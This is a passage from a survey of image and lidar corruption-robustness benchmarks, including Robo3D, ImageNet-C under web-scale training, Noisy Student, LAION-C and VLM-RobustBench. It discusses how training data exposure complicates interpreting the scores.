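*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced another benchmark for lidar alone. Two of its four test sets are also called KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, so readers need to know which benchmark a score under either name comes from to interpret it. Robo3D's eight corruption types, each at three severities, are fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing beams, crosstalk from other cars' lidars, missing echoes from dark vehicles, and a change to a sparser sensor.

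Its fog shows how far these corruptions are from a filter on a photograph. The pulse has to cross the fog twice, so an echo of strength *i* from a distance *d* weakens to

$$i\,e^{-2\alpha d},$$

where α is the density of the fog. With α = 0.03 per metre, an echo from 30 metres away keeps 17% of its strength. The program also calculates the echo from the fog droplets. If that one is stronger, the sensor registers a point in mid-air and misses the object behind it.

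To simulate missing echoes, the program deletes points from vehicles but leaves the ground-truth bounding boxes unchanged, because a black car is still there even when no laser echo returns from it.

Robo3D's main score is an mCE in which a standard network replaces AlexNet as the baseline. For labelling points, that network is MinkUNet. Kong and colleagues tested 34 networks and concluded that recent ones with record scores on clean data, three of which they named, are less robust than this older baseline. The last column averages the corruption errors, excluding crosstalk.

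| Network | mCE on SemanticKITTI-C | Crosstalk | Other seven types |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinkUNet | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| WaffleIron | 109.5 | 186.1 | 98.6 |
| 2DPASS | 106.1 | 171.7 | 96.8 |
| GFNet | 108.7 | 198.9 | 95.8 |

All three are slightly better than MinkUNet on the other seven types together, so the conclusion rests on crosstalk alone.

GFNet's weakness to crosstalk also does not carry over to another sensor. On Robo3D's nuScenes-C, recorded with 32 laser beams instead of 64, its corruption error for crosstalk is 45%, less than half of MinkUNet's. Its error for motion blur instead rises, from 62% on SemanticKITTI-C to 153% on nuScenes-C. A network's robustness to a particular corruption can therefore depend on the sensor that recorded its training data. Kong and colleagues noted such inconsistencies in general and suggested that networks trained on sparse scans learn to tolerate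 local noise but are fragile when points are missing throughout the scan.

Training on scenes that mix pieces of different scans lowered MinkUNet's mCE from 100 to 86.0 and raised its clean mIoU from 62.8% to 69.2%. Kong and colleagues then lowered the mCE to 83.2 by varying the size of the grid cells into which the network sorts the points, and by training it to give matching predictions for full scans and scans with points removed at random. They removed points at random instead of imitating a particular corruption because real corruption patterns are hard to predict. However, at least three of the eight test corruptions also remove points.

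### Recent driving benchmarks and their training rules

Kong and colleagues left out combinations of faults. *MSC-Bench* (2025) adds them, with sixteen corruption types for camera and lidar together. In some, a camera fails while the lidar has crosstalk or missing echoes. This matters for detectors that combine both sensors, because if a test damages only one at a time, the detector can rely on the other.

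Recent papers differ in the data they train on before testing. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) trains only on clean scans and tests on Robo3D's sets without further training. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) adds noise in an early training stage and tests on the corruptions of Dong and colleagues. It also compares several kinds of training noise against different test corruptions. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) trains on clean data for its main results and presents a comparison on known corruptions separately. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses only rain, fog and strong sunlight from KITTI-C, but adds real fog from the DENSE dataset, recorded over more than 10,000 kilometres of driving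 in northern Europe.

*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains its detector on equal numbers of clean scans and corrupted copies, using the same six corruption types and severity as the test. The paper states this and limits its conclusions to that mixture. One baseline is an ordinary detector trained only on clean scans, so any lead over it includes the benefit of training on the test corruption types. The comparison with a full-size detector retrained on the same mixture is fairer.

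## Models trained on web-scale data, and LAION-C, 2019 to 2026

The ImageNet-C rules discourage training on the fifteen corruption types but allow any other dataset. These rules were easy to follow when most networks were trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. From 2019 on, the lowest errors came from networks trained on hundreds of millions of web images, which include blurred snapshots, grainy night scenes and heavily compressed files. These networks have probably seen many of the test corruptions during training, although nobody included them deliberately. A low error on ImageNet-C therefore no longer shows that a network can handle corruptions that are new to it.

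### Noisy Student

In 2019, a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram photographs had an mCE of 45.7%, compared with 76.7% for a ResNet-50. In the same year, Xie and colleagues reached 28.3% with Noisy Student. They took extra training images from JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million images, and ignored its labels.

1. The researchers train a first network, the teacher, on the labelled ImageNet photographs.
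2. A small network sorts the JFT images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers keep only images on which its confidence is above 30%, and at most 130,000 per class, which leaves 81 million different images.
3. The teacher assigns class probabilities to each of these images.
4. A second network, the student, learns from the ImageNet labels and the teacher's probabilities together. The program alters each of the student's images with two random operations and switches off random parts of the student. The teacher works without these disturbances, which are the "noise" in the method's name.
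5. The student becomes the teacher of the next student. The best network came from three such rounds.

Part of the improvement came from the network's size. The same design, EfficientNet-L2, had an mCE of 42.5% without any JFT images, and Noisy Student lowered this by another 14 points.

Xie and colleagues removed the ImageNet validation photographs from JFT so the student could not memorise them, but it could still learn what blur and noise look like from the remaining ones. The confidence filter may have limited this by removing badly damaged images, which the small network was probably unsure about.

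### The fall in error since 2019

The table gives percentages, and lower is better. The first four rows come from Xie and colleagues and the other five from *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a network with about seven billion parameters that learned from unlabeled images.

| Network | Learned from | Clean error | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 24.0 | 76.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Instagram images and their tags | 14.6 | 45.7 |
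| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet | 14.5 | 42.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | ImageNet and JFT | 11.6 | 28.3 |
| EVA-CLIP | Images with text | 12.1 | 33.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 10.9 | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 12.7 | 24.1 |
| Perception Encoder | Images with text | 10.7 | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 11.6 | 19.6 |

DINOv3's 19.6% appears to be the lowest published score on ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* doesn't specify the metric in its results table, but mCE is the usual one. If the figures were plain error rates, DINOv3's mCE would be about 25%, which would still be the lowest in the table. The last five networks also received larger images than the others, which can lower mCE. Noisy Student's mCE was 30.0% on 224-pixel images and 28.3% on 299-pixel ones.

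If the scores are mCEs, there is little room left for improvement. A network with a clean error of 11.6% would have an mCE of about 15% even if corruptions did not increase its error. Corruptions would lower DINOv3's accuracy by only about four points, compared with 37 for a ResNet-50.

### Whether exposure explains the scores

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argued that such scores have become hard to interpret. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words, and easily found similar images for all four groups of corruptions. A network trained on this collection could do well on ImageNet-C because it is robust in general, or because it was trained on similar corruptions.

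Earlier networks also trained on some blurred or grainy images, since ImageNet's photographs came from web searches too, but models trained on web-scale data see more of them. Training on such images, like deliberately training on particular corruptions, is a problem only when someone uses the ImageNet-C score as evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar conditions.

Training on web-scale data alone doesn't guarantee a good score on ImageNet-C. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, an early network trained on 400 million web images with captions, averages only 25.7% accuracy on the benchmark, with 13.0% on Gaussian noise and 17.6% on reduced contrast. The results table doesn't give the severity. If it is 5, as in most work on adaptation, CLIP's advantage is modest, because an ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 18% at that severity. In *Robustness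 of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), a larger CLIP network also lost 9.4% of accuracy on ImageNet under frosted glass blur.

The number of training images matters less than it would if exposure to corrupted images during training fully explained robustness. Zimmerli and colleagues measured how often changing an image turned a right answer into a wrong one, averaged over six kinds of change, including ImageNet-C's corruptions. Having ten times as many training images was associated with a failure rate about 3 points lower, while having ten times as many parameters was associated with a rate about 13 points lower. Larger networks also tend to have more training data, so these two effects are hard to separate. The most robust network was DINOv2, which was trained on a carefully selected collection of images. Two SigLIP networks came close to it but used about 155 times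 as many training images.

In a test of 84 CLIP models under ten corruption types, the design of the image network strongly affected how sensitive the models were to blur, according to a summary in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

Mintun and colleagues' results on ImageNet-C-bar are also evidence that exposure is not the full explanation. The Instagram-trained ResNeXt-101 kept more than 90% of its gain there, even though corruptions such as concentric sine waves are presumably much rarer on Instagram than blur.

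The most direct test would be to remove the corrupted images from a web collection, train a network on the rest and measure how far its score falls. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) prepared such a test for artistic style by selecting parts of LAION that contain none of the styles in the corresponding test sets. Doing the same for corruptions would be harder, because a large share of web photographs are JPEG files and mild blur is very common.

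### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues took another route and designed distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. Each has five levels.

| Distortion | What the program does | Levels 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with part of another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 and 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Moves regions sideways, separates the colour channels and adds horizontal lines | 4 regions moved by 8% of the width, 20 by 200% |
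| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short line segments, each in the average colour of its area | 224 and 60 columns of lines |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 and 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes small patches of other photographs at random places | 100 and 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14-by-14 grid | Changes of 50 and of 150 to 255, out of 255 |

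(The paper's text describes the mosaic numbers as the number of tiles along each side. But accuracy falls as the number rises, which makes sense only if it is the width of a tile, as the caption indicates.)

People can't choose among 1,000 classes in a quick experiment, so Li and colleagues combined 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool. They removed pictures that showed objects from two classes and used 273 validation photographs for each class. They then applied six distortions at five levels to these 4,368 photographs, producing 131,040 test images.

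### Three arguments that LAION-C is less familiar

The first argument is the search described above, which found images in LAION like those in ImageNet-C. But Li and colleagues don't describe a similar search for their own distortions. LAION probably contains some photo mosaics and glitch art, since both are established genres and the glitch distortion is based on a public program for making glitch art.

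Their second argument is that LAION-C is harder. They tested 58 vision models on LAION-C and on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. The better models all did well on ImageNet-C, but their LAION-C scores varied widely. Li and colleagues reasoned that models can nearly solve a test either because it is familiar or because they generalise very well, and that a test that is much harder for the same models is probably less familiar.

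But a test can also be hard because the images contain little information. Li and colleagues chose the strength of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could only guess at level 5. Low accuracy at that level is therefore partly a result of how they built the test.

The third argument uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images in a network's feature space. If the features have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, which record how the features vary together, then

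$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The distance from LAION, measured with features from a CLIP network, was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This measurement doesn't depend on accuracy, so it avoids the problem with the second argument.

However, FID describes whole collections and has the weakness that Mintun and colleagues found in distances between averages. If one in 10,000 of LAION's 400 million images were glitched, a network would train on 40,000 glitched images, but the averages would hardly change. FID also reflects both what the pictures show and how they are damaged. Separating the two would require measuring the distance from LAION to the same photographs without distortion.

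Together, the arguments make it likely that LAION-C is less similar than ImageNet-C to the training images in LAION, but they don't show that LAION-C's distortions are absent from web data.

### The fine-tuning test

To check that the distorted images could still be classified, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer trained on two billion LAION images and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. The figures are percentage accuracies over all five levels.

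| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 57% to 88%, removing about 70% of the errors. This is the best answer to the objection about difficulty, because the network could not have learned to recognise objects in images that no longer contained enough information. Accuracy rose from 19% to 90% on the strongest vertical lines, but reached only 48% on the strongest mosaics. Li and colleagues accept that these mosaics and the strongest stickers may be too hard.

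The test shows that fine-tuning on LAION-C's distortions helps a great deal, but before 2019 training had also helped with nearly every distortion that researchers tried. To test whether LAION-C is less familiar to the network than ImageNet-C, researchers could fine-tune the same network on ImageNet-C's corruptions. If the network has already learned those corruptions from web data, it should improve much less on them than on LAION-C.

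ImageNet-C scores remain a fair guide to how networks rank on LAION-C, even though networks have been exposed to corruptions on the web and LAION-C's distortions are much stranger. Li and colleagues compared 40 networks that had at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, and found a Kendall's tau of 0.66 between their scores on the two tests. Ignoring ties, this means that the tests put 83% of pairs of networks in the same order and 17% in opposite orders, since Kendall's tau is the difference between those two shares.

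### Giving up "common" corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose noise, blur and fog because these occur in real photographs. One LAION-C corruption pastes 1,200 small photographs over a scene, which no camera does. Li and colleagues accept this lack of realism, writing that truly new corruptions may have to be "highly artificial", and they present LAION-C as a stand-in for unforeseen problems in general.

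LAION-C can help to show whether a network copes with images unlike its training data, but a score on stickers and mosaics is weak evidence of how the network would handle rain on a lens. The benchmark stays useful only while researchers keep its distortions out of training. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on them except for analysis, but the fine-tuning test shows how much anyone could gain by ignoring the request.

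### People against networks

Nineteen students each classified 600 distorted images in a darkened laboratory, giving 11,400 answers in total. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. In the human trials of 2018, each image was visible for only a fifth of a second.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. The best network, out of the 16 for which Li and colleagues list full results, differs from row to row.

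| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |

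The best networks roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and easily beat them on the other three. One network, EVA, averaged 67.5% accuracy over all six, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 19.9% for a ResNet-50. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the best person on each distortion was the best of only about six.

EVA and the runner-up, EVA-02, were first trained to fill in hidden patches of images, using 30 to 38 million images instead of billions. Li and colleagues suggest that this training may help with recognizing objects behind shapes and stickers. If so, part of the networks' lead comes from a similarity between training and test, which LAION-C was meant to exclude.

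Networks may also use clues that people ignore. At level 5, the shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of the object on average, and Li and colleagues think some networks guess the object from the background.

To see whether people and networks fail on the same images, they calculated the error consistency

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where *p*ₒ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a person and a network are each correct on 80% of images. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is 0.08/0.32 = 0.25. The measured values were mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, so networks that match people in accuracy still make largely different mistakes.

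Li and colleagues call the result a "paradigm shift" from people outperforming networks to networks outperforming people. In the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, a vision transformer trained on 14 million images was already more accurate on average than people. LAION-C extends that result to distortions that are less likely to appear in the networks' training data.

### Multimodal models in 2026

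The multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer written questions about images, averaged 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of LAION-C, above the average person's 47.0%. When GPT-4o misidentified an image covered with stickers, it often named something in the stickers instead of what the larger picture showed. Both models date from 2024, and there seem to be no published results on corrupted images for the leading closed models of 2026.

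Smaller models with downloadable weights have been tested thoroughly. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) altered the images in two sets of multiple-choice questions in 49 ways, each at up to three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. They tested eleven models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, nine of them in the main comparison.

A multimodal model can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone. Saxena and colleagues therefore measured the visual gain, which is the accuracy with clean images minus the accuracy with no image, and divided the damage by it:

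$$\text{relative corruption error}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{accuracy on altered images}}{\text{visual gain}}.$$

A value of 100% means that the altered image is no more useful than no image. On MMBench, where answers depend more on the image, the value averaged only 3.5% to 7.7% across all settings. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 3.5 percentage points from clean scores of 85% to 91%. The models often lost little accuracy even under severe noise and compression.

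A few alterations did far more damage. An upsampling operation and elastic transformation caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. Frosted glass blur at its lowest strength caused an average loss of 8 points, while strong darkening caused a loss of less than 2. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile", and that the damage is hard to predict from how bad an image looks to a person.

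Some of the drops in score may occur because changing the picture can make the expected answer wrong. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than nearly every strong corruption did, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10 points. These changes can alter the right answer to questions such as what colour a car is or what lies above the table, but the test still scores responses against the original answer.

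On the other set, MMMU-Pro, the models seem even less affected, and one did slightly better on average with altered images. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the models answered only 31% to 42% of these questions correctly with clean images, and removing the images lowered their scores by only 7 to 17 points. That left little room for altered images to lower their scores.

Researchers have also begun to adapt the ImageNet-C approach to multimodal models, as in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026). In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), a multimodal model answered questions about photographs with five kinds of corruption at three severities. Its accuracy was between 58% and 61% at every strength of Gaussian noise. It fell from 60% to 55% under the strongest blur, but was higher under the strongest overexposure (61%) than under the mildest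 (57%).
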